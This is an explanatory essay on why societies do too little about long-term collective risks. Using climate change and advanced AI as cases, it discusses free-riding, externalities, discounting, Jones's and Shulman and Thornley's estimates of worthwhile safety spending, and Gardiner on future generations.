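# Why societies do too little about long-term collective risks: human error, costs left to others, and the cases of climate change and AI

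## What does it mean to say that a society under-responds to a risk?

Collective risks are possible losses that fall on many people and that no single person can prevent. Climate change is the standard example, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may be another. Societies often seem to do less about such risks than the danger warrants, and economists, psychologists and political scientists disagree about why. Some blame faulty judgement, while others think people judge the danger well enough but do little because most of the damage will fall on people in other countries or future generations.

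In the Peoples' Climate Vote 2024, the largest stand-alone opinion survey on climate change, 80 percent of people worldwide wanted their governments to take stronger action (University of Oxford, *80 percent of people globally want stronger climate action by governments*, 2024). Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments themselves aim to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to strive for 1.5°C. In October 2026, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated that the world could still warm by 2.6°C by 2100 if every country kept its latest pledge in full, and by 2.8°C under current policies (Al-Monitor, *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action*, 2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) put warming under current policies at 2.7°C and reported that climate action had "essentially stalled for five consecutive years".

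Americans are similarly worried about AI. In a poll that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC released in October 2026, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). The government's response so far consists mostly of voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord that Trump called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Each company promises to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor check them, and have a board committee read the auditor's findings. The companies have since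 agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Congress has only drafted bills. Talks between the parties in the Senate stalled in September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). At the start of December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, but none had become law (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

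### Too little by what standard?

Societies are doing something about both climate change and AI. Global greenhouse gas emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a summary of the same UN assessment. All three AI bills would let the government block dangerous models. A society under-responds to a risk when it does less about it than some stated standard requires, so nobody can check a claim that efforts like these are too small until the person making it names the standard.

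Whether a society under-responds to a risk depends on the standard used, and three matter most: the interests of people now alive, the interests of everyone who will ever live, and people's own stated wishes. Suppose a sea wall would cost a country $100 million today. It would save people now alive $60 million in flood damage over their lifetimes, and save people not yet born another $300 million. The country does well to leave the wall unbuilt if only the living count, but under-responds badly if everyone does. The third standard depends on what people say they want. Many of the living care about their grandchildren, and if most say they would pay for the wall, a government that refuses to build it under-responds by that standard, even though building it would leave the living poorer.

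For AI, the interests of people alive today and of later generations may be closer, because a catastrophe in the next few decades would harm people alive today as well as those who would have come after them. But people alive today would also benefit from fast progress, for instance in medicine, so anyone who counts only their interests has to weigh those benefits against the danger.

Stated wishes seem the easiest standard to apply, since pollsters can ask people what they want. Polls are good evidence of the direction in which people want policy to move, but most leave out how much people would give up to move it. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66 percent wanted more regulation of AI, including majorities in both parties, and only 12 percent wanted less, yet AI still came second to inflation and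 the economy. Most respondents in the Associated Press poll also rated economic growth as highly important.

A goal that governments have written down is a firmer standard. UNEP's lowest path back to 1.5°C, on which warming would first peak at around 1.7 to 1.8°C, requires global emissions to fall by 45 percent by 2035. Carbon Brief reported that current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 percent from their 2025 level. Governments are therefore missing their own target, whatever the living owe the unborn. AI has no equivalent of the Paris temperature goal. The accord that Rugaber and colleagues describe commits companies to procedures, so the claim that society does too little about AI rests either on polls or on individual estimates of the danger, which vary enormously.

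### What "irrational" can mean

People who deplore inaction on climate change often call it irrational, by which they may mean a fault in people's beliefs or in their actions. A belief is rational when it fits the believer's evidence, and an action is rational when it serves the agent's aims, given what the agent believes. Suppose a woman who lives by a river has read flood records that point to a one-in-fifty chance of a flood each year. If she still puts the chance at one in a thousand, her belief is irrational, though skipping insurance makes sense given that belief. If she accepts the one-in-fifty estimate and wants insurance but keeps putting off the phone call, her belief is rational and the fault is in her delay.

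Now suppose that only a levee would protect her, and the town plans to fund it from donations. She knows the risk and wants the levee, but her fifty dollars will almost certainly not decide whether the town builds it, so she keeps the money. If she cares only about her own costs and safety, she has made no mistake in what she believes or does. But if all her neighbours reason the same way, the town gets no levee, and they all end up worse off than if everyone had paid.

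Individual rationality concerns what best serves one agent given what the others do, while collective rationality concerns what would best serve all of them together. A society has no mind of its own, so calling it collectively irrational means that its members would have preferred a different outcome from the one they got. This can be true even when nobody has made a mistake.

Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worries that AI will take his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He is about right about how little one person can influence the course of AI. Governments can have a similar problem with one another. According to Fortune, Trump has resisted a slowdown in AI because of concerns that China would gain an advantage. If leaders in both countries reason like this, both may develop AI faster than either would choose to if it could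 count on the other to slow down.

### The economists' vocabulary

Economists have studied problems like the levee for a century, and most of the terms come from them. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no say in it, such as the soot from a factory on its neighbours' washing. "Cost-offloading", which economists call externalising costs, means taking the benefit of an action while its costs fall on others, now or later. The term doesn't imply ill will. A commuter who drives to work offloads a small part of the trip's cost onto people in Bangladesh and people born in 2080, and can do this without thinking about them. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, described the same pattern among countries when he said that "those least responsible are suffering first and worst", in a statement that Al-Monitor quoted.

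A public good is something everyone can enjoy whether or not they paid for it, and in the pure case one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. It is just as hard to keep people from using a common-pool resource, such as fish in the open sea, but whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. A stable climate is a public good, while the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit before it passes a given temperature is a common-pool resource that countries are using up. Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it, as the woman by the river would if her neighbours built the levee without her. In a collective action problem, all would gain if all contributed, but each gains by not contributing.

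The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which we reduce a future cost or benefit to compare it with one today. At 3 percent, a loss of $100 fifty years from now counts the same as a loss of about $23 today.

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the British economist Arthur Pigou analysed costs that fall on outsiders, such as the damage from factory smoke, and saw taxes as a way to correct them. Paul Samuelson defined public goods mathematically in "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954) and pointed out that each person has a reason to understate how much they want such a good, in the hope that others will pay. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to pursue interests that all their members share, unless something rewards or compels individual contributors, and that small groups with much at stake organise more easily. The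 biologist Garrett Hardin made the common-pool case famous in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), in which herdsmen ruin a shared pasture because each keeps the whole profit from an extra animal and bears only part of the damage. Hardin took the example from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. Even earlier, David Hume remarked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand will hardly manage it, since each will try to leave the burden to the rest.

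### Four explanations and what they predict

The simplest explanation of under-response is that people misjudge the risk. They may underrate a danger because it is slow, abstract or without precedent, and so do little about it. Polls in which majorities already say AI is developing too fast and climate policy is too weak are some evidence against this explanation, but they don't rule it out, because someone can agree that a danger is serious and still underestimate its size by a factor of a hundred.

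According to the cost-offloading account, people judge the danger roughly correctly but do too little to prevent it because they would pay for prevention while others got most of the benefit. For example, a country that cuts its emissions pays for the cuts, but the whole world shares the benefit. Similarly, an AI company can keep the profit from cutting corners on safety while exposing everyone to the risk.

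People may also care less about what happens decades from now. This is easy to confuse with leaving costs to others, since future generations are among those others. Imagining a single immortal ruler who owned the entire planet helps separate the two. She would have nobody to leave costs to, but if she cared little about the distant future, she would still let the climate deteriorate.

The remaining explanation is conflict within countries. A climate policy may benefit most people slightly but harm a coal company, its workers and their town badly. The losers organise, lobby and vote on the issue, while the winners hardly notice what they stand to gain. Political scientists call this distributive conflict. Climate Action Tracker leans towards this explanation when it describes governments as choosing between continued support for the fossil fuel industry and solutions that are now cheaper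 than ever. AI fits less neatly, because leaders of the companies that regulation would bind have themselves called for a slowdown so that the rules can catch up.

Experiments, elections and the record of climate policy can help tell these explanations apart. The table shows what to expect if each were the full explanation.

| Main cause of under-response | If people were better informed | If the costs fell on those who cause them, at the same date as before | If opponents received compensation |
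|---|---|---|---|
| People misjudge the risk | Response grows | Little change: they underrate their own share too | Little change |
| The costs fall on others | Little change | Response grows | Little change: each leaves the paying to others |
| People care less about the future | Little change | Little change: the cost still comes late | Little change |
| Organised losers block action | Little change | Losers fight the new rule | Response grows |

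The phrase "at the same date as before" matters because a carbon tax, the usual way of making polluters pay, changes both who bears the cost and when, by bringing it forward to today. Drivers will buy less petrol when the price rises whether they underrate climate change, are indifferent to foreigners or discount the future, so a fall in emissions after a tax is weak evidence of why they were emitting so much. Legal liability is a better test, because those responsible pay only once the harm occurs. One of the three American bills, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. A developer who had been leaving costs to others should then take more care, while one who thought the harm unlikely or far off would carry on much as before. The test fails for the very largest disasters, because no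 company could pay the damages.

None of the three changes helps much if the problem is that people care little about the future. A benefit that arrives early should help in that case, such as the cleaner air that follows when a coal plant closes.

In practice the causes mix. An industry with a lot to lose may pay for advertising that casts doubt on the science, and the public then misjudges the risk, but only because organised opponents misled it. Voters may also be careless about what they believe because the harm from their mistakes falls mostly on other people. So when an information campaign fails, misjudgement may still be part of the reason, and one has to find out who was paying for the opposite message and how much the audience itself stood to lose by staying wrong.

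## Is too little being done even by the standards of people alive today?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimated how much would be worth spending to make AI safer if only people alive today counted. In most of the cases Jones tried, the answer was at least 1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, and it was often far more. People who want more spent on preventing human extinction often point to the huge number of people who could live in future centuries, but these estimates don't depend on that argument.

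Jones starts from the value that American agencies already place on saving a life, about $10 million. This figure is based mostly on the extra pay people want for dangerous work. If workers ask for $1,000 more a year to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. At the same rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than the American economy produces per person in a year, roughly $85,000, but spread over twenty years it is $5,000 a year.

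Covid-19 gives a rough check on whether people would pay so much. The disease carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and Americans cut back economic activity so sharply that they gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP. Jones treats the comparison cautiously, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount to give up.

### How the sum works

Jones imagines one person who stands for the whole population and divides income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. Spending more on safety lowers the chance of death but leaves less to consume in the meantime, so the person should keep moving money into safety until the last dollar buys no more than it costs. The condition for that is:

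s/(1−s) = e × p × V

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, p is the chance of extinction, and V is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending is e, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one percent.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose the person spends one percent more on safety. This costs s/(1−s) percent of their consumption. The risk p falls by e percent, and each unit of avoided risk is worth V times a year's consumption, so the gain is e × p × V percent of consumption. At the best level of spending, the cost equals the gain.

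For V, Jones divides $10 million by average yearly consumption of $56,000 and gets about 180. For p, he assumes a 1 percent risk over the next two decades. He sets e at 0.01, which he considers cautious because 1 percent more spending would then lower a 1 percent risk only to 0.9999 percent. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so it could be worth spending about 1.8 percent of GDP, or roughly $500 billion a year for the United States.

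This calculation treats e as fixed, but the effect of extra money surely depends on how much people are already spending, so Jones lets e vary in the full model. His baseline is a 1 percent risk ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

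The answer is so much higher mainly because e is 0.275 instead of 0.01. V is about 100, lower than in the rough calculation, partly because a 40-year-old will have only thirty years left when the danger arrives, and partly because people who have given up a sixth of their income miss each further dollar more. The condition still holds, because 0.275 × 0.67% × 100 is a little under 0.19, which corresponds to a share of about 16 percent.

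Changing one assumption at a time moves the result a good deal, though it never falls below 5 percent of GDP in the cases Jones lists:

| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, percent of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| The risk is 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
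| A year's GDP removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

More effective spending can lower the best budget, as in the sixth row, because less money then does most of the job.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, and the share of it that could be removed ranged from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

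The rough calculation always recommends some spending because it holds e fixed. In the full model, spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar spent on safety is worth more than a dollar of consumption. Jones gives a simple test for this, which multiplies three numbers and recommends spending if the result is above 1. In the baseline, eliminating the removable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP to the people who face it, spending lasts ten years, and a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, so the result is 3. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the result would be 0.3 and the best budget would be zero.

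The 8.1 percent figure is the average of the budgets that would be best if people knew which set of assumptions was true. Someone who doesn't know has to choose a single budget for all of them, and the best one could be higher or lower than 8.1 percent.

### The case for one government acting alone

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about the United States government in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the method its agencies apply to road safety and pollution. They consider disasters that would kill at least five billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of such a disaster over the next hundred years at 10 percent or more for AI, 3 percent or more for engineered pandemics and about 5 percent for nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 17 percent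 (1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95).

Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85 percent per decade. Since the disaster would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, each American's risk of dying in it is at least five ninths of that figure. Shulman and Thornley then allow for people who will die of something else first and estimate the risk at about 1 percent per decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

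They then price a set of programmes to reduce the danger. The largest item is the Biden administration's plan against biological threats, which would cost about $176 billion over ten years. A network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens would cost about $122 billion. They allow up to $10 billion for reducing nuclear risk, another $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and a small sum for enforcing the treaty against biological weapons. The total is about $320 billion, but they assume a cost of $400 billion to be safe.

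Shulman and Thornley assume that all this would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. Even at $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They also suppose the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. At a discount rate of 7 percent, the benefit is still worth $646 billion today, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. With assumptions they find more realistic, the benefits are over twenty times the costs.

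### How much people spend now

Philanthropists pay for much of the AI safety research done outside companies. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a list of grantmakers, Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as the year before. Its running total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder in the field, gave around $1 billion in 2025, but AI safety is only one of about a dozen causes it supports. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several major donors have much of their wealth tied up in AI, so a crash in the industry could also cut AI safety funding.

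These figures aren't totals, because they leave out what AI companies and governments spend on safety themselves. Even so, they are far below the spending levels in Jones's results. If grantmakers gave $3 billion a year to AI safety, which is probably too high, that would be about 0.01 percent of American GDP. Reaching 1 percent would take about $280 billion a year, more than a quarter of the worldwide AI investment forecast in Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). Company safety budgets would have to be enormous to close the gap.

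In Jones's simulations, the best budget was above zero but below 1 percent of GDP in fewer than 2 percent of runs. If his model is right, today's spending is almost certainly wrong. The right amount would be either nothing, because the risk is small or hard to reduce, or many times what people spend now.

The climate shortfall is easier to measure. Countries emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. If they keep all their pledges, including those that depend on outside help, emissions in 2035 will still be 16 billion tonnes above UNEP's lowest path back to 1.5°C and 6 billion above its path for staying below 2°C, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Against UNEP's 1.5°C path from a year earlier, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. The gap is smaller under the new path because that path allows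 warming to exceed 1.5°C for a time and starts the cuts in 2025.

People now alive would not necessarily gain from closing these gaps. Every five years of emissions at the current level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming, and on the lowest path temperatures peak around 2050, when many of today's adults will still be alive. Climate Action Tracker lists more than 50,000 deaths in Europe last summer among the effects of a changing climate. But much of the benefit from cutting emissions today will come after most people now alive have died, so whether cuts are in their own interest depends heavily on how much damage warming does in the next few decades. The economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimate that this damage is high enough for a large country to gain from cutting its emissions even if other countries don't.

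### What a shortfall would rule out

If these calculations are roughly right, neither indifference to future generations nor free-riding between countries can be the full explanation for doing so little. Jones gives no weight to the unborn and still usually gets a budget far above present spending. In Shulman and Thornley's calculation, the United States pays the entire cost and counts only American lives, and the benefits still exceed the cost. A government that looked after its own living citizens would therefore fund the programmes whatever other countries did.

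Both causes could still make the shortfall bigger. Counting just one future generation nearly doubles Jones's baseline budget, from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. Shulman and Thornley also describe a hypothetical $1 trillion programme that would reduce the risk by the same 0.1 points. On their cautious assumptions, the programme would cost the United States more than the country gained, but it would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the bill. Free-riding could well prevent such a programme.

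The argument that one country would gain by acting alone is much stronger for safety research than for slowing down AI development. A government that spends money on safety research or on watching for new diseases keeps much of the protection even if other countries do nothing. One that slows down its own AI companies may fall behind a rival and still face the danger from the rival's systems.

People's impatience about their own futures is harder to rule out as an explanation, but the $400 billion package's benefits to living Americans would exceed its cost at any discount rate up to almost 10 percent a year, well above the rates that most agencies use. The remaining explanations are misjudgement, conflict between groups inside a country, and free-riding among its citizens and companies.

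### Objections

The probabilities are the easiest part to dispute. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Both figures are well above the 1 percent Jones uses, but there is no record of past extinctions to check them against. Shulman and Thornley note that researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly when the wording changed slightly. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction from AI in the next decade is 0.1 percent can accept Jones's whole model and conclude that the best budget is zero. That person sees no under-response to AI because they disagree about the probability, not because they are short-sighted.

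Even without AI, Ord's figures for pandemics and nuclear war give each American about a 0.4 percent risk of death per decade. There is also a case for the pandemic programmes that doesn't depend on guesses about unprecedented events. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. If the programmes prevented a fifth of such pandemics, they would be worth up to $32 billion a year, slightly more than they would cost. This is the firmest evidence in either paper that a government could make its living citizens better off by spending more.

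The effectiveness of spending is even less certain than the risk. Jones tries a wide range of values because nobody has measured how much spending a year's GDP on AI safety would reduce the risk. His baseline budget would be more than $4 trillion a year for the United States alone, about four times what the world invests in AI. His smaller budgets seem more plausible, since it is hard to see who could usefully spend $4 trillion a year in the near future.

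Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and judge whether the programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That seems plausible, but on their cautious assumptions, the package would cost living Americans more than it was worth to them if the true reduction were below about 0.08 points. AI accounts for more than half of the total risk in their calculation but only about 3 percent of the cost, so we can't tell much from the result about whether the AI part is worth its cost.

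*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models in more detail how an AI company could find the resources for safety. The company divides its computing power between its customers, safety research and research into more capable systems. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25 percent to 14 percent. The size of the fall depends on assumptions about how quickly safety research makes progress, so it is no better evidence than Jones's figures that spending on safety works. But it does suggest that a company could reduce the risk without delaying new systems.

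That matters for an objection from Jones's own earlier work. In "The AI Dilemma" (2024), he asked how large a one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10 percent a year. He found that people should accept fairly large risks if AI also lengthened their lives. Suppose AI would raise a 40-year-old's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80. Even with a one-in-three chance of dying at once, their average would still be about 53 years. Higher income alone justifies less risk, because each extra dollar matters less to someone already rich.

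This is a strong argument against stopping AI for the sake of people alive today, but not against spending money to make it safer. If AI will make life longer and better, surviving its arrival is worth more, so people should spend more to make sure they do. When Jones raises the value of a life from $10 million to $15 million, partly to allow for such benefits, the best level of safety spending in his model rises from 15.8 to 20.2 percent of GDP. The two papers' conclusions differ only when greater safety means waiting longer for the benefits, and in Gan's model most of the available safety doesn't require a longer wait. Taking computing power only from customers came within one percentage point of the best plan tested that also cut research into more capable systems.

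Both calculations also assume that policy is a single choice made by someone who pays all the costs and receives all the benefits. In a real population, 20-year-olds have many more years to protect than 80-year-olds, and a tax to pay for safety would fall on them unevenly. Companies also make many of the decisions about safety, and Jones acknowledges that the externalities of AI labs' actions are "huge" and that the result without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. His model can show that a population would be better off spending 1 percent of its income on safety, but one person who spent 1 percent of their own income would hardly change the risk.

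## Why does it pay to leave the costs of a risk to others?

Suppose a hundred people can each pay 10 into a shared project, and each payment creates benefits worth 50, shared equally by the group. Every payment gives 0.5 to each member, including the one who paid. If all hundred pay, each receives 50 and comes out 40 ahead. But any of them can do better still by keeping the 10, because they lose only the 0.5 that their own payment would have brought back.

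| Others who pay | Your gain if you pay | Your gain if you don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.5 | 0 |
| 50 | 15.5 | 25 |
| 99 | 40 | 49.5 |

Refusing is better by 9.5 in every row, so each person's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. But if everyone refuses, they all get nothing. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) give the general condition for this kind of trap as bN > 1 > b > 0, where b is what a contributor gets back from each unit they contribute and N is the number of people. Here b is 0.05 and bN is 5, so each unit is worth five units to the group but only a twentieth of a unit to the person who contributes it.

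This calculation assumes that people care only about their own gains. Someone who valued other members' gains a fifth as much as their own would pay, because 0.5 plus a fifth of 49.5 is 10.4, slightly more than the cost. Experiments are needed to find out how selfish people are in practice.

### One person's share of survival

Spending to prevent a catastrophe works the same way. The $400 billion package that Shulman and Thornley priced would lower each American's risk of death over the decade by about 0.055 percentage points. At $7 million per life, that reduction is worth about $3,850 to each person, compared with about $1,200 for an equal share of the bill. But someone who gave $1 million on their own would buy only one 400,000th of the package and get about one cent's worth of safety for themselves. So Jones's large budgets make sense for a whole population, even though they don't for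 a person acting alone.

A government can avoid this problem by taxing everyone to pay for the package. The arithmetic therefore explains why individuals don't pay for it, but not why the United States government doesn't.

Part of the answer may be that people can also leave the work of persuading a government to others. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, an entry in an economics dictionary, gives the example of farmers who would all benefit from a tariff on imported crops. One farmer's dues to a lobbying organisation hardly affect whether the tariff passes, and farmers who don't pay still get the higher price if it does. Someone who wants the government to spend more on preventing pandemics is in the same position. Voting takes much less time and money than lobbying, though, so free-riding among citizens better explains why pressure groups are weak than why people vote as they do.

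### When someone does pay

A smaller group would solve the problem in the opening example. If there were four members instead of a hundred, each payment would return 12.5 to the payer, who would then gain by paying even if nobody else did. As Olson explains, a member who acts alone gets a tenth of the resulting benefit in a group of ten identical members, but only a millionth in a group of a million. Members of a small group also notice when one of them stops contributing, which nobody would in a group of a million. If one of two large firms stops lobbying for their industry, the other feels the effect at once, so the two have a reason to make a deal.

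Safety from extinction differs from the example because people don't divide it among themselves. Adding one more American doesn't reduce anyone else's protection, and the million-dollar donor would get one cent's worth of safety whatever the country's population. A larger population still makes the failure worse, because more people lose out when nobody pays.

A group may also include one member with enough at stake to pay alone. If one of the hundred received 30 percent of the benefits, that person's payment would return 15, and the other 99 could benefit for free. Olson calls this "exploitation of the great by the small". The large member will still pay only as much as suits them, which is usually well short of what would be best for the group.

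Chen and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Collective action in an asymmetric world*, looked for this pattern in the pledges countries made before the 2015 Paris climate conference. They estimated how far each pledge would cut emissions below the level otherwise expected. Larger economies promised disproportionately more. The rank correlation between the size of an economy and its promised cut per dollar of national income was 0.34 across 106 countries, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Countries with higher past emissions also promised disproportionately more. Both results held when Chen and Zeckhauser controlled for other factors, including income per person and exposure to climate damage. The countries most vulnerable to climate change, however, did not make larger pledges.

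This fits Olson's theory reasonably well. The result for vulnerable countries also makes sense, because the Maldives could disappear under the sea but can't prevent that by cutting its own emissions. However, pledges are easy to make, and large past emitters may have promised more because they felt responsible or worried about their reputations, motives that are not part of Olson's argument.

Inequality between countries also makes it harder to reach a deal. Countries of similar size could agree that each should pay the same, and none could reasonably expect to pay less. Chen and Zeckhauser contrast China, which would gain a lot from controlling emissions, with landlocked Laos, which would gain little. Two such countries have no obvious way to split the costs, and each can argue for the split that suits it.

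Large groups without a dominant member need selective incentives, Olson's term for rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributed. Unions have made membership a condition of employment, and farm organisations have deducted dues from the rebates that farmers receive from cooperatives. Like taxes, these arrangements get people to contribute to a shared benefit. People who worry about a catastrophe don't share a workplace or a cooperative, so they have few ways to put pressure on one another to contribute.

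### Total effort, the best effort and the weakest link

The incentive to contribute also depends on how contributions combine. The economist Scott Barrett set out the main possibilities in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006).

Limiting climate change depends on total effort, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. The first cuts cost a country very little and bring it some benefit, so most countries will make them even if they act only in their own interest, but they will stop long before the point that would be best for the world. If countries free-ride, we should therefore expect them to do too little, but not nothing. Cuts in some countries can also raise emissions elsewhere, because polluting industries gain an advantage in places without limits.

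A new vaccine depends on the best single effort. An American charity funded research on both main polio vaccines, now used worldwide. A country will probably pay for such an effort alone if its own benefit exceeds the entire cost, as Barrett thinks was true of the United States and polio. If only the combined benefit to several countries exceeds the cost, they have to coordinate, as European governments did to build the CERN physics laboratory. Vaccines for tropical diseases often go undeveloped because the countries that would benefit most can't afford the research.

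Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, since one country that fails to eliminate it leaves every other country exposed. The incentives can still be good, because once all the other countries have eliminated the disease, the last one can end the need for vaccination by eliminating it too. Ending smallpox saved the United States about $150 million a year, while all the outside assistance to the campaign totaled about $98 million, so the United States could have paid the entire sum and recovered it within a year. Even so, the campaign had barely enough money and nearly failed, so a strong incentive to pay does not guarantee that anyone will.

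AI safety research resembles vaccine research, because one laboratory may discover a method that all the others can use. If a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, holding back dangerous systems is more like eradicating smallpox, in that everyone has to take part. But restraint in AI is harder to achieve, because a developer may gain a lead by ignoring limits that all its rivals accept, whereas a country gains nothing by keeping smallpox.

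### Is safety a commons or a public good?

Safety from catastrophe is a public good, like a stable climate, while the opportunity to take risks is more like a commons. Suppose the world is willing to accept a 1 percent chance of disaster from AI over the next decade. If one company's project uses up 0.8 percentage points of that, only 0.2 points are left for everyone else.

The distinction matters mainly for the choice of remedy. A government can protect a fishery by issuing licences and keeping other boats out, and it could similarly restrict the training of the most powerful AI models to licensed companies. Safety research and disease monitoring need taxes or donations instead, because people who refuse to contribute would still be protected. Barrett thinks the similarities between the two problems probably matter more than the differences at the international level, where free-riding undermines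 both fishing limits and public goods. No world government exists to enforce licences or collect taxes.

### Leaving costs to later people

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues in *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2006) that leaving harm to future generations is a worse problem than leaving it to other countries, because future people cannot threaten or reward those alive today, as countries can with one another. He points out that much of the harm from today's emissions will arrive long after people have enjoyed the cheap energy, and cites an estimate that 17 to 33 percent of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the atmosphere a thousand years from now.

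To isolate the problem, Gardiner imagines generations that never overlap. Almost every generation would rather all of them limited pollution than none did. But once a generation has the power to choose, it does better for itself by polluting, whatever the others do.

To adapt the opening example, suppose each generation chooses whether to pay 10 for protection that is worth 50 to the next one. If all of them pay, every generation after the first receives 50, spends 10 and gains 40. The first generation only loses 10, so it has no selfish reason to begin. Each later generation would also do better by refusing, because it can't change what earlier generations have already done. In an ordinary collective action problem, everyone gains if everyone contributes, but here the first generation loses even then, and later generations can't punish it for refusing.

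Gardiner adds that delay makes the problem worse. A generation that delays adds more carbon to the atmosphere and builds more fossil-fuel power stations, so later generations face greater damage and a more expensive transition.

Real generations overlap, and parents care about their children. Gardiner thinks this complicates the basic problem but doesn't solve it. That seems right for harms centuries away, but less so for harms within the lifetimes of today's children, who will soon be able to vote. Governments can also make later people share the cost of protection, for example by borrowing to build a sea wall and leaving part of the debt to the future taxpayers the wall will protect. Markets help where somebody owns the thing at risk. An old farmer has a reason not to exhaust the soil, since buyers will pay less for ruined land. But nobody owns the climate, and nothing forces a government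 that borrows from future taxpayers to spend the money on them.

Governments that represented only people now alive could still find it worthwhile to cooperate on emissions, but they would agree on much smaller cuts than governments that also represented future citizens. A successful climate treaty could therefore solve the problem between countries without solving most of the problem between generations. Gardiner suspects that people like to treat climate change as a dispute between countries partly because this distracts from what they are doing to their descendants.

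### Why markets and governments underinvest in survival

Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, applied these ideas to human extinction in a May 2026 lecture, published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He starts from the premise that protection against extinction is worth more to society than to whoever pays for it. He then lists five reasons why societies underinvest in it, three of which are ways of leaving costs to others.

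One reason is that future people can't vote, bargain or sue for damages, so their interests count only as far as people alive today care about them. Leigh calls extinction "the ultimate market failure" because most of those with a stake in preventing it have not been born. This reason depends on a moral view that he states openly. Someone who thinks that people who never exist can't lose anything would reject it, but could still accept the other reasons.

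Survival is also a global public good, so each government can hope that others will pay for safer laboratories and controls on AI.

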